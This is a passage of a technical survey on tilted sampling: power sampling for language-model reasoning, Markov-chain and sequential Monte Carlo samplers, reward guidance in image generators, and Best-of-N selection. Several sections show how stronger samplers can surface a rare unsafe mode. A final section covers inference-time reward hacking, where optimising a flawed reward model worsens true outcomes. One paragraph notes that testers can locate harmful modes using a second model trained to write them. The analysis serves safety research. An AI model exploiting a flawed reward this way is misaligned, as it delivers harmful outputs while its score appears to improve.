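this is a tilt whose reward is the log-probability that the base model gives to its own output, with β = 1/(α − 1). They mostly used α = 4, so β is 1/3. Their motive was a debate about reinforcement learning. Several groups had found evidence that such training mainly raises the probability of solutions the model could already write, an effect they call sharpening. If so, sampling from a sharpened distribution might give the same improvement without training.

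This tilt's effect on a rare mode depends on how many texts share the mode's probability. Suppose ordinary replies are 100 tokens long, with two equally likely choices for each token, and the unsafe mode is a single memorised text with probability 10^-6. Raising probabilities to the power α = 4 gives the memorised text a weight of 10^-24. The 2^100 ordinary replies have a combined weight of about 5 × 10^-91, so the target distribution puts almost all its probability on the unsafe text. If the mode's probability were instead spread evenly over 2^100 texts, the tilt would cut its share from 10^-6 to about 10^-24.

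People often confuse power sampling with low-temperature decoding, which also favours probable text but takes less computation. At every step, low-temperature decoding raises the probabilities of the possible next tokens to the power α, rescales them to add up to one, and draws a token. (Its temperature is 1/α and is unrelated to β.) A two-token example, adapted from Karan and Du, shows the difference. Suppose the text ab has probability 0.44, and ba and bb have 0.28 each. With α = 2, power sampling produces ab with probability 0.44²/(0.44² + 0.28² + 0.28²), or 55%. Low-temperature decoding chooses the first token using only the probabilities of a and b, which are 0.44 and 0.56. It picks a with probability 0.44²/(0.44² + 0.56²), or 38%, because it doesn't account for b's probability being split between two less probable texts.

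A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that low-temperature decoding divides p(y)^α by a product of normalisers, one for each step, so it matches the power distribution only if that product is the same for every text. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact correction, which multiplies each low-temperature token probability by a look-ahead factor. This factor is the average of p(rest)^(α − 1) over the base model's completions, where p(rest) is the probability of the completion. It is the value function of the tilt in another notation, and it is as hard to compute as the other value functions.

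### Regenerating the end of a text

Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings instead. Their program generates text in up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it tries ten times to revise the text so far. Each time, it picks a position uniformly at random, keeps the text before that position, regenerates the rest by low-temperature decoding, and accepts or rejects the new version. On mathematics problems, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

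They tested it on Math500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For comparison they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with models trained on mathematics problems. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
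| Qwen2.5-7B, Math500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Math500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming. Its answers also stayed varied. As Karan and Du drew more answers per problem, pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k, kept rising for power sampling but levelled off for GRPO.

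Low temperature alone accounts for much of the improvement, though, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math500. The revisions add the rest. Accuracy rose steadily up to ten attempts per block and then stayed about level. This plateau is weak evidence that the chain had mixed, because a chain stuck in one mode would also stop improving. Karan and Du warn that mixing times can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

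### Sampling or searching

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the existing programs never get near the power distribution. They attribute the better scores to the programs' search for probable texts.

They ran Metropolis–Hastings chains for 400 steps and compared them with a greedy hill climber, which leaves the proposal probabilities out of the acceptance rule. As α grew, the chains behaved more like the hill climber, accepting almost only texts of higher probability and then stalling. This happens because the probabilities of two versions of a long passage can differ by tens of nats, where one nat is a factor of e. If the proposals come from the base model and the new version is 10 nats less probable, the chain accepts it with probability e^-10 when α is 2 and e^-30 when α is 4. A 400-step run would almost never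 accept such a version at either value, so the exact value of α hardly matters.

How closely this describes Karan and Du's program depends on its proposals. They draw proposals at temperature 1/α, so most of the acceptance ratio cancels, leaving only the ratio of the per-step normalisers from low-temperature decoding. The chain therefore tends to keep the version whose next-token distributions were more concentrated. These differences still add up over hundreds of tokens, so this chain can stall too.

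*Power-SMC*, a sequential Monte Carlo method by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), uses the same normalisers as weights. They proved that among proposals that do not look ahead, decoding at temperature 1/α makes the weights as stable as possible at each step. With 64 particles processed in parallel, the method scored 71.5% on Math500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for the Markov chain. On the same hardware, it took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the chain took 28 times as long.

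But the weights still become unequal, because some particles pass through more uncertain stretches of text than others. Talwar and colleagues found that at α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of a resampling, and by the end of generation all 64 particles shared only 6 distinct prefixes. On one Math500 problem, the log-probabilities of the samples lay in nearly the same narrow band for α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although the true distributions differ. Azizi and colleagues had reported a milder version of this collapse, with about 14 distinct ancestors left after a typical resampling. To counter it, they raise α gradually over the first 100 tokens, which improved accuracy on Math500 by about two points.

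To find out whether the weights matter, Talwar and colleagues replaced them with a crude rule. They decoded 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them to restore the number to 16. This Best-of-N with resampling makes no attempt to match the power distribution. The table gives its accuracy on Math500, followed by its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions:

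| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, highest average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
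| Power-RLOO | no result | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On Math500, the crude rule achieves most of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature decoding: 6.9 of 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.9 of 4.9 for Phi-3.5-mini, and all of it for the Instruct model. Selecting probable texts is therefore enough to explain the mathematics results. On GPQA, Power-SMC roughly ties with low-temperature decoding, so there is little gain to explain, and the crude rule does worse than low-temperature decoding with all three models.

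Talwar and colleagues make a similar objection to the look-ahead factor, which Ji and colleagues estimate by averaging over sampled continuations. The terms in the average can differ by hundreds of nats, so the most probable sampled continuation almost entirely determines the result.

### Training a model towards the power distribution

An accurate sample might still be better, despite these results. To test this, Talwar and colleagues trained the model itself to approximate the target, using a method called Power-RLOO. It maximises the usual penalised reward, with the base model's log-probability as r. They started training from low-temperature decoding, so that the model had to learn only the look-ahead factor, and raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4.

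The benefits varied by model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method got the best scores of any method on both benchmarks. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored three points below Power-SMC on Math500. With the plain Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed into very short outputs and gave no usable result. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening helps only if the base model already favours good answers, and that the other methods avoid the collapse because they fail to reach the target distribution.

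The collapse follows from the target itself. Like the memorised unsafe text described above, an almost empty reply is improbable, but a single text holds all of its probability, while each long reply is far less probable. Chat-tuned models are partly protected because they have learned to write replies of a reasonable length. Probable text can also have other faults, such as repetition. In a separate test of power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports no gain over ordinary sampling on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but a gain of about four points on 30 newer ones. The share of outputs that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

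Power-RLOO is a limited test. Its training loss equals KL(q‖p*) minus the unknown log Z, so the loss can show which of two models is closer to the target, but not how far either is from it. Missing a mode also adds little to this direction of KL, as in the one-in-a-million example, so a Power-RLOO model's loss could fall steadily while the model drops whole lines of reasoning. The training used only one random seed. With one answer per problem, a score near 77% on 500 problems also has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is larger than the Instruct model's lead over Best-of-N on Math500.

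One result does favour gentle tilting. At α = 1.5, the trained Instruct model solved more problems than the untrained one when each had many attempts, so it was reaching solutions that the base model rarely writes. This advantage disappeared at higher α.

### More correct texts and worse answers

Some users draw several answers and take the most common one. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found in August that power sampling can make the chosen answer worse, even though it moves probability towards correct solutions.

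Suppose two correct solutions have probability 0.15 each, one wrong solution has 0.20, and the remaining half is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. The correct answer leads by 30% to 20%. With α = 4, the thinly spread half becomes negligible, and the shares grow to 39% for the correct answer and 61% for the wrong solution. A single sample is now more likely to be right than before, but a majority vote will usually pick the wrong answer.

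Yang and colleagues tested this with three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and physics problems. They drew eight base samples per problem and weighted each by p(y)³, the factor by which α = 4 tilts the base model. This weighting lowered the score in seven of nine cases compared with an equal vote. The worst case was Nemotron-4B on olympiad-style mathematics, where the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% of a single sample. In one case they examined closely, the average share of correct texts rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by an average of 13 points to trailing it by 7.

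The experiment does not produce fresh samples from the power distribution. With only eight texts and such uneven weights, the most probable text often determines the result of the vote by itself. But on 1,118 questions from another benchmark, weighting the particles of one Power-SMC run gave the same answer as eight separate runs 99.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also propose a fix, which replaces the log-probability with the text's rank among texts for the same problem and stops increasing the weight near the top. This beat the equal vote in five of nine cases and never lost by more than about one point. With their settings, the ideal form of this tilt changes the relative weight of any two outputs by at most a factor of e. A memorised unsafe text would therefore stay rare, whereas the power distribution could make it nearly certain.

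### Restarting where the model had a choice

Other groups kept the power distribution as the target and tried to make the chain mix faster. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) observe in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a long solution contains only a few major decisions, such as whether to use induction or contradiction. If that decision comes at token 10 of 3,000, a restart position chosen uniformly falls at or before it once in 300 steps on average. In the other steps, the chain only rewrites details of its current proof.

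Their program restarts mostly at positions where the entropy of the model's next-token distribution has just jumped. It includes the probability of choosing each position in the acceptance rule, so the target distribution stays the same. To test whether jumps mark decisions, they regenerated Math500 solutions 16 times from each of the positions with the largest and smallest jumps. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of attempts for large jumps and 47% for small ones.

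They proved that, for an idealised tree of solutions, the mixing time grows with the number of decisions k, whereas with uniform restarts it grows at least as fast as T/b, where T is the length of the text and b is the position of the first decision. The theorem assumes that entropy jumps only at decisions and that all complete solutions are about equally probable, but a rare mode violates the second assumption.

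The new restarts raised accuracy on Math500 from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 68.7% to 68.8% for Phi-4-mini. Using about the same number of tokens, the method also beat low-temperature Best-of-N in five of six comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) likewise uses the model's uncertainty to guide the restarts.

This is evidence against the claim that simple selection does just as well, but it doesn't show why the chain does better. Zhou and colleagues found that their samples were also more probable under the base model than those from uniform restarts, which could result from a better search just as easily as from a better sampler. A test on a target that can be sampled exactly, like the one Golowich and colleagues built for sequential Monte Carlo, could distinguish between the two explanations.

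### A flat chain and a sharp chain

Parallel tempering, an established method in physics, runs several chains at once with different values of α. A chain with small α moves freely between modes, and a chain with large α concentrates on the most probable texts. From time to time, two neighbouring chains offer to exchange their texts, and they do so with probability

min{1, exp[(α_sharp − α_flat)(log p(y_flat) − log p(y_sharp))]},

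where y_flat and y_sharp are their current texts. If the flat chain has found a more probable text, the sharp chain always takes it. It can therefore jump to another mode without passing through the improbable texts in between. The rule leaves each chain's target unchanged, and the program already knows the probabilities it needs.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, applied this to language models and corrected a fault in earlier power samplers. When a text ended early, those samplers regenerated it only up to its current length, so a text could become shorter but never longer. In a two-token example with α = 2, the faulty chain stays at a TV distance of 1/2 from the target however long it runs, while the error of the corrected chain shrinks by a factor of 5/8 at each step.

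With four chains that exchanged texts, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% on Math500, 60.1% on GPQA and 78.3% on two years of AIME problems. A single chain with the same total number of tokens scored 85.6%, 59.1% and 75.3%. Four chains that never exchanged texts scored 86.0%, 57.6% and 76.7%. Exchanging texts thus seems to help modestly, and the gain on AIME over chains without exchanges is one problem in 60. Running four chains takes nearly four times as much memory for stored model states as running one.

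### Proposals that can reach a rare mode

These repairs help a chain cross between modes that the base model visits fairly often. Suppose instead that the first token decides whether a text is unsafe, and that the unsafe choice has probability 10^-6. Low-temperature proposals with α = 4 choose it with probability of about 10^-24, so they make the crossing far harder and mostly sharpen the mode the chain is already in. Restarting at entropy jumps doesn't help, because the entropy of such an uneven choice is only about 0.000015 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even one. In parallel tempering, the flattest chain Theodoropoulos and colleagues allow is the base model itself, which still needs about a million fresh starts to find the unsafe mode before it can pass it on to the other chains.

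A proposal can also be flatter than the base model. If only two first tokens are possible, drawing the first token at temperature 2 and the rest normally proposes the unsafe mode about once in a thousand steps. In the example with reward 14β, the chain takes about 1,000 steps to reach the mode and stays for about 1,200. It still spends 55% of its time there, but it mixes roughly a thousand times faster. This works less well with real vocabularies, because a higher temperature also raises the probability of tens of thousands of other unlikely tokens.

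A tester who knows which type of harmful text to look for can find it faster by drawing one proposal in a hundred from a second model trained to write it. The acceptance rule corrects for the resulting bias, as long as the program can compute the probability of every proposal. If the second model's texts resemble those the base model would write in that mode, the chain reaches the mode in about a hundred steps. This does not help with harmful modes that the tester has not thought of.

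## Reward guidance in image generators: too much pull within a mode, no choice between modes

Developers often use reward guidance with image generators. It pushes the image towards a higher reward while the image is still forming, whereas a Markov chain revises finished outputs. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, June 2026) shows that the usual form of guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution, even in examples simple enough to solve by hand. It pulls samples too strongly towards high reward within a mode, and it can leave the modes' shares unchanged from the base model.

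### Guidance and its shortcut

A flow model starts from random noise at time 0 and follows a learned velocity until time 1, when the image is finished. At time t, the partly denoised image x is distributed like a finished image multiplied by t plus noise multiplied by 1 − t. Diffusion models work similarly but add fresh noise during generation, and the theory covers both.

The same x could lead to many finished images, called its completions. As before, the value function V(x) is the average weight of these completions, where a completion with reward r has weight exp(λr) and λ = 1/β. Exact guidance adds a multiple of the gradient of log V to the velocity. With a suitable noise schedule, the finished images then follow the tilted distribution exactly.

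Since exact tilting is NP-hard for some rewards, V cannot be easy to compute in general. In practice, programs use plug-in guidance, which draws k completions, averages their weights, and uses the gradient of the logarithm of this average. The number k is usually small because the program must differentiate through both the network and the reward. On one graphics card, FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, took 7 to 15 seconds to generate an image without guidance, 11 to 23 seconds with k = 1, and 37 to 76 seconds with k = 8.

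*Diamond Maps* (2026) and *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) train networks that produce a completion in one or a few steps, so each completion takes less computation. The estimate becomes exact as k grows. With a finite k it is still biased, even if every completion is a perfect sample, because taking the logarithm of the average weight introduces bias even though the average itself is unbiased.

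### Past the best image

Suppose an output is a single number, the base model is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The tilted distribution is also Gaussian. Its mean has moved from μ towards a by a fraction of the distance, the pull:

true pull = 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²).

The tilt also multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + 2λσ²). For plug-in guidance with k = 1, Dandapanthula and Boffi derived

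plug-in pull = √(πλσ²) exp(−λσ²) erfi(√(λσ²)),

and a variance factor of exp(−2λσ²). Here erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. The results for three strengths of tilt are:

| λσ² | True pull | Plug-in pull | True variance factor | Plug-in variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

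A pull above 1 means the average output lies beyond a, the point with the highest reward. This happens when λσ² exceeds about 0.85. In one test, the base model has mean 0 and variance 0.5 along the direction of the reward, a is 2.5, and λ is 3. The correct mean is 1.9, but plug-in guidance with one completion gives a mean of 3.1. The outputs also vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.35.

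The error arises because, with k = 1, the only completion gets all the weight whatever its reward. Suppose the completions of x have mean m and variance s². Exact guidance weights each completion by exp(λr), which moves their mean from m towards a and divides the gap between the mean and a by 1 + 2λs². The exact push is proportional to this smaller gap. With one completion, the push is proportional to the full gap between m and a, so it is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λs². If λσ² is 1, the push is three times too strong at the start, when s² equals σ², and correct at the end, when the image is finished and s² is zero.

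More completions help, but very slowly. Whatever the weights, the weighted mean of k completions can't lie outside their range, and the largest of k Gaussian draws is on average at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the mean. If λσ² is 1 and a is five standard deviations from μ, the correct weighted mean at the start is 3.3 standard deviations from μ, and reaching it on average takes at least 260 completions. If a is ten standard deviations from μ, it takes more than four billion.

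Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a version of this argument for the finished outputs. They show that the outputs for k completions can be paired with those for one completion so that the two outputs in each pair are at most a constant times √(ln k) apart. Going from 8 completions to 64 raises this limit by only 41%.

### Reducing the strength early on

Because the size of the error is known in the Gaussian case, a program can divide it out. The method is called reward damping, and it replaces λ with

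λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λs_t²), where s_t² = σ²(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²σ²).

If λ and σ² are both 1, the strength is a third of λ at the start, half of λ at t = 0.5, and all of λ at the end. With this strength, one completion gives the exact guidance on average for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, without extra computation.

A real image distribution has no single σ, so users have to choose it by trial. Most of the FLUX.1 experiments used σ = 0.1 and λ = 100. This again makes λσ² equal to 1, so the strength starts at a third.

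### Two modes and a flat reward

For the second failure, the base model has two equal bumps, at −5 and 5 in the simulation. The reward is zero on the right and −R on the left, so it penalises one mode by a constant. The true tilt gives the better mode a probability of

1/(1 + exp(−λR)).

Plug-in guidance gives it one half, for any finite k. Best-of-n over independent guided runs gives it 1 − 2^(−n).

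The reward is constant on each side of zero, so its gradient is zero at every completion except one exactly on the border, which has probability zero. Guidance therefore adds nothing to the velocity, so each run is an ordinary sample from the base model. Best-of-n returns the penalised mode only if all n runs end there.

The penalised mode's share of the outputs shows how Best-of-n first corrects the miss and then overweights the better mode:

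| Sampler | Penalised mode's share |
|---|---|
| True tilt, λR = 1 | 26.9% |
| True tilt, λR = 5 | 0.67% |
| Plug-in guidance, any k | 50% |
| Best-of-2 | 25% |
| Best-of-4 | 6.3% |
| Best-of-8 | 0.39% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.0015% |

Best-of-n gives the penalised mode the correct probability only when n = log₂(1 + exp(λR)). With λR = 1, two runs are almost exactly right, and eight make the penalised mode about 70 times too rare. With λR = 5, the correct n is between seven and eight, and two runs leave the mode 37 times too common. In the simulation, guidance with k = 1 reached the better mode in 50.2% of trials. Best-of-n reached it in 74.0% for n = 2, 93.1% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8, close to the predicted 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

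Suppose the penalised mode consists of unsafe images. Dandapanthula and Boffi do not consider this case, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. With λR = 5, the target contains unsafe images 0.67% of the time, but guidance produces them half the time, about 75 times too often. A developer might not notice if the reward also includes a smooth term for attractive images, because guidance makes the images in both modes more attractive and raises the average reward, even though the penalty has no effect when k = 1. Best-of-8 would reduce the unsafe share to 0.39%, slightly below the target, which is desirable if the reward is right to penalise that mode.

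For the one-in-a-million mode with a flat reward of 14β, plug-in guidance leaves the probability at 10^-6 instead of raising it to 55%.

### Rewards with a slope, and guidance without gradients

The theorem assumes that the reward has no gradient within a mode. A classifier that outputs the probability of unsafe content may come close to meeting this condition, since its output barely changes among clearly unsafe images or among clearly safe ones. Many other rewards have a gradient within modes. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump centred at 3, plug-in guidance sent more outputs to the better mode.

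A slope helps little if the mode is very rare. With one completion and a smooth reward, guidance follows, on average, the gradient of the average reward over completions. In the one-in-a-million example, that average is 0.000014β when the image is still pure noise, while the true log V is 0.79. The push towards the mode stays negligible until x is already fairly likely to end there.

Guidance can also be estimated without the reward's gradient. In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) restate the known identity that the exact correction is the mean of the completions weighted by exp(λr), minus their ordinary mean, divided by the noise variance. This can be estimated from reward values alone, so in principle it works even where the reward is flat. But the sample must contain completions from both modes. With two equal modes, a few completions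 from pure noise are enough at the start, whereas even a thousand would almost always miss the one-in-a-million mode. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) proposes a gradient-free estimator of this type and notes the same limitation, that the estimate can be very noisy when high-reward regions are extremely rare.

Even with equal modes, guidance towards the true tilt can end in the wrong mode when it is estimated from a finite number of completions. This sometimes happened in *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026), which tested modes at −3 and 3 with a reward of 10 on the positive side. The paper's alternative follows the gradient of the average reward instead of the gradient of log V. Without the logarithm, the estimate is unbiased if the completions are exact samples.

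This steepest guidance chose the right mode in the test, but its output distribution did not match the tilted distribution. This is expected because, for a smooth reward, its push equals the average push of plug-in guidance with one completion. A second version adds noise and a term that draws samples back towards the base model, and its outputs came close to the tilted distribution.

Takakura and colleagues report large gains in reward on images. For one prompt, a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, gave FLUX.1 images an average score of 0.05 without guidance, 0.45 with the gradient-free estimator of the exact guidance, and 1.66 with steepest guidance. The last score could reflect better sampling or stronger over-optimisation, and the reward alone is not enough to tell which, because too much pull also raises it.

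Kim and colleagues build the comparison between samples into the guidance. Their program generates N images together. At several steps it predicts the finished form of each, finds the one with the highest reward, and pulls the others towards it. The method ranked first in 29 of 36 comparisons with sequential Monte Carlo and ordinary Best-of-N. They proved that the method corresponds to sample-based guidance in the limit of large λ, where the true tilt would give the penalised mode zero probability. A softer version weights the images by their rewards instead of choosing one, and its strength can be adjusted.

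### A checkerboard with a known answer

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested both failures together on points spread uniformly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump near the centre, with λ = 10. Rejection sampling gave exact samples from the tilt for comparison. They measured the mean reward and the total spread, which is the sum of the variances in the two directions:

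| Method | Mean reward | Total spread |
|---|---|---|
| True tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Plug-in guidance, k = 1 | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Plug-in guidance, k = 8 | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Although the reward has a slope here, guidance still left too many points in distant squares, with four times the correct spread. Using eight completions helped only a little. Best-of-4 over guided runs had the opposite problem because it combined strong selection with the excessive pull of each run. Damping corrected this almost completely.

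Best-of-2 without damping does nearly as well, but probably because it selects too weakly between squares and pulls too strongly within them, and the two errors offset each other. The right n and damping therefore depend on each other, and for real images there is no exact sample to tune them against. The two averages could also match the target even if one distant square had the wrong share.

### What carries over to FLUX.1

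The within-mode evidence for FLUX.1 consists of four example images per setting. One reward was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner minus the brightness elsewhere, and plug-in guidance increased it by removing the welder the prompt asked for. When the reward was blueness, a fox lost its orange fur. With ImageReward, a picture of a miner was not split into scenes above and below ground as instructed. Damped guidance kept the welder, the orange fur and the split scene. Dandapanthula and Boffi judged it at least as good as undamped guidance with eight completions, and it used an eighth of the computation per step.

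These images fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the checkerboard because nobody knows what the true tilt looks like for FLUX.1. A strong enough tilt towards blue might also remove a fox's orange fur, and it is debatable whether an image that has lost its main subject has changed within a mode.

The test of choosing between modes asked for a desert diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". A second model, which answers questions about images, gave the probability that the word was clearly shown, and the reward was the log-odds of that answer. The average probabilities, based on 20 images per method, were:

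| Method | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Plug-in guidance, k = 1 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Plug-in guidance, k = 8 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Selection clearly helped, and with 16 images guidance made almost no difference. This supports the claim that the starting noise largely determines the outcome. But according to the theorem, guidance should have no effect, and guidance with k = 1 apparently lowered the score it was meant to raise, so some other fault, such as distorted letters, must have contributed. The figures for single images are also uncertain, by about 0.10 for guidance with k = 1 and 0.07 without guidance.

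The closed forms assume a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. Such a schedule needs infinite noise at time 0, so practical programs use a milder one. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate that the milder schedule causes the opposite error, too little pull and too much variance, which partly offsets the plug-in error. The FLUX.1 program also rescaled every guidance gradient to length one and applied guidance in only 5 of its 28 steps. The value of 1.08 for the pull therefore cannot be assumed to hold in an image generator, though excessive pull also appeared in tests with unequal modes, tilted bumps and a reward with two peaks.

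A Gaussian also cannot represent the failure in which a guided image stops looking like a photograph. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) describes guided images that a classifier assigns to the requested class although they do not resemble real members of it. Early guidance can push an image away from natural images of that class, and later steps cannot bring it back. Damping may reduce this problem by weakening the early push, but the Gaussian formulas do not predict when the problem will occur.

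## Best-of-N with a flawed reward: when a better sampler finds more unsafe outputs

The earlier sections mostly assumed the reward was correct and asked how closely a sampler matches the tilted distribution. Suppose again that the reward of 14β on the one-in-a-million mode is a mistake and the mode's outputs are harmful. An exact sampler for the tilt returns a harmful output 55% of the time. Best-of-N returns one with probability 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^N, which is about 0.01% for N = 100, 9.5% for N = 100,000 and 63% for N = 1,000,000.

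Extra draws also improve the quality of ordinary replies, so the safest N is not always the best one. Suppose the quality of ordinary replies is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward model ranks them correctly, and a harmful reply counts as −100 on the same scale. The best of N ordinary replies has an average quality of N/(N + 1), while the expected damage from harmful replies is about N × 10^-4. The average true quality is about 0.98 at N = 100, 0.90 at N = 1,000 and zero at N = 10,000, even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

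This is a form of reward hacking, in which stronger optimisation of an imperfect score makes the true result worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Their theorem says that as N grows, the average true reward under Best-of-N either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. This is correct if true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, as in the example, but they state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If an excellent mode with probability 10^-9 scored even higher than the harmful one, the average would rise again at very large N.

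### When more draws give worse answers

Accuracy can begin to fall within a few hundred draws. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected the one that a small reward model, OASST, scored highest. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On hard reasoning questions from BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Errors that reduce accuracy this much within 512 draws must be far more common than one in a million.

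Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the turn by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few draws, the averages of the two groups matter most. With many draws, their spreads matter more, because the highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation. If right answers have the higher mean μ_c but wrong answers have the larger spread σ_w, the wrong answers catch up at around

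n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Widening the second spread to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7.

To check this, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. It fits two Gaussian curves to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. The rule saved computation and improved accuracy where extra draws were harmful.

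However, the rule cannot protect against the one-in-a-million mode. The curves reflect only ordinary replies until a harmful output appears, and by then that output is already the highest-scoring candidate, so stopping returns it.

### How much a reward error can cost

Huang and colleagues analyse the sampler's regret, which is the average true reward of a comparison policy π* minus that of the sampler. The true reward r* and the reward model r̂ both lie between 0 and R_max. Two quantities determine the regret. The first is ε², the reward model's average squared error over base outputs. The second is the averaged form of the coverage C, which is the mean of π*(y)/p(y) over outputs y drawn from π*.

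They proved that for any algorithm, however many draws it makes, there are problems on which its regret is at least

¼ √(C ε²).

The size of this bound follows from how wrong the reward model can be on rare outputs. Suppose π* returns only outputs from a set with total base probability 1/C. The reward model can be wrong about all of them by √C · ε, and this adds only (1/C) × Cε² = ε² to its average squared error. With ε = 0.001, R_max = 1 and C = 10^6, the error on these outputs can be 1, the full range of the reward. A reward model this accurate on average may still fail to distinguish a brilliant one-in-a-million reply from a worthless one. More draws cannot fix this because they add no information about r*.

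For Best-of-N, they bound the regret, up to a constant factor, by

R_max C log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because good outputs are more likely to be among the draws. The second term rises, because Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any output by up to N. The average squared error over Best-of-N's outputs is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most √(Nε²). The worst case for a given N is a large error on outputs with total probability near 1/N, which are rare enough to add little to ε² but common enough for N draws to find. The harmful mode is such a case at N = 1,000,000.

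Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order

(R_max C ε² log(R_max/ε))^(1/3).

As the reward model improves, this falls only as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound falls as ε. Huang and colleagues proved that Best-of-N cannot do better in general, for any choice of N. Best-of-N matches the lower bound, up to a logarithm, when the largest value of π*/p is about equal to the average.

### A sampler that distrusts high scores

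Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential tilt with a straight line. Its target distribution is

p(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This target maximises the average score minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base model, which grows much faster than KL when an output becomes far more probable. The algorithm has two stages:

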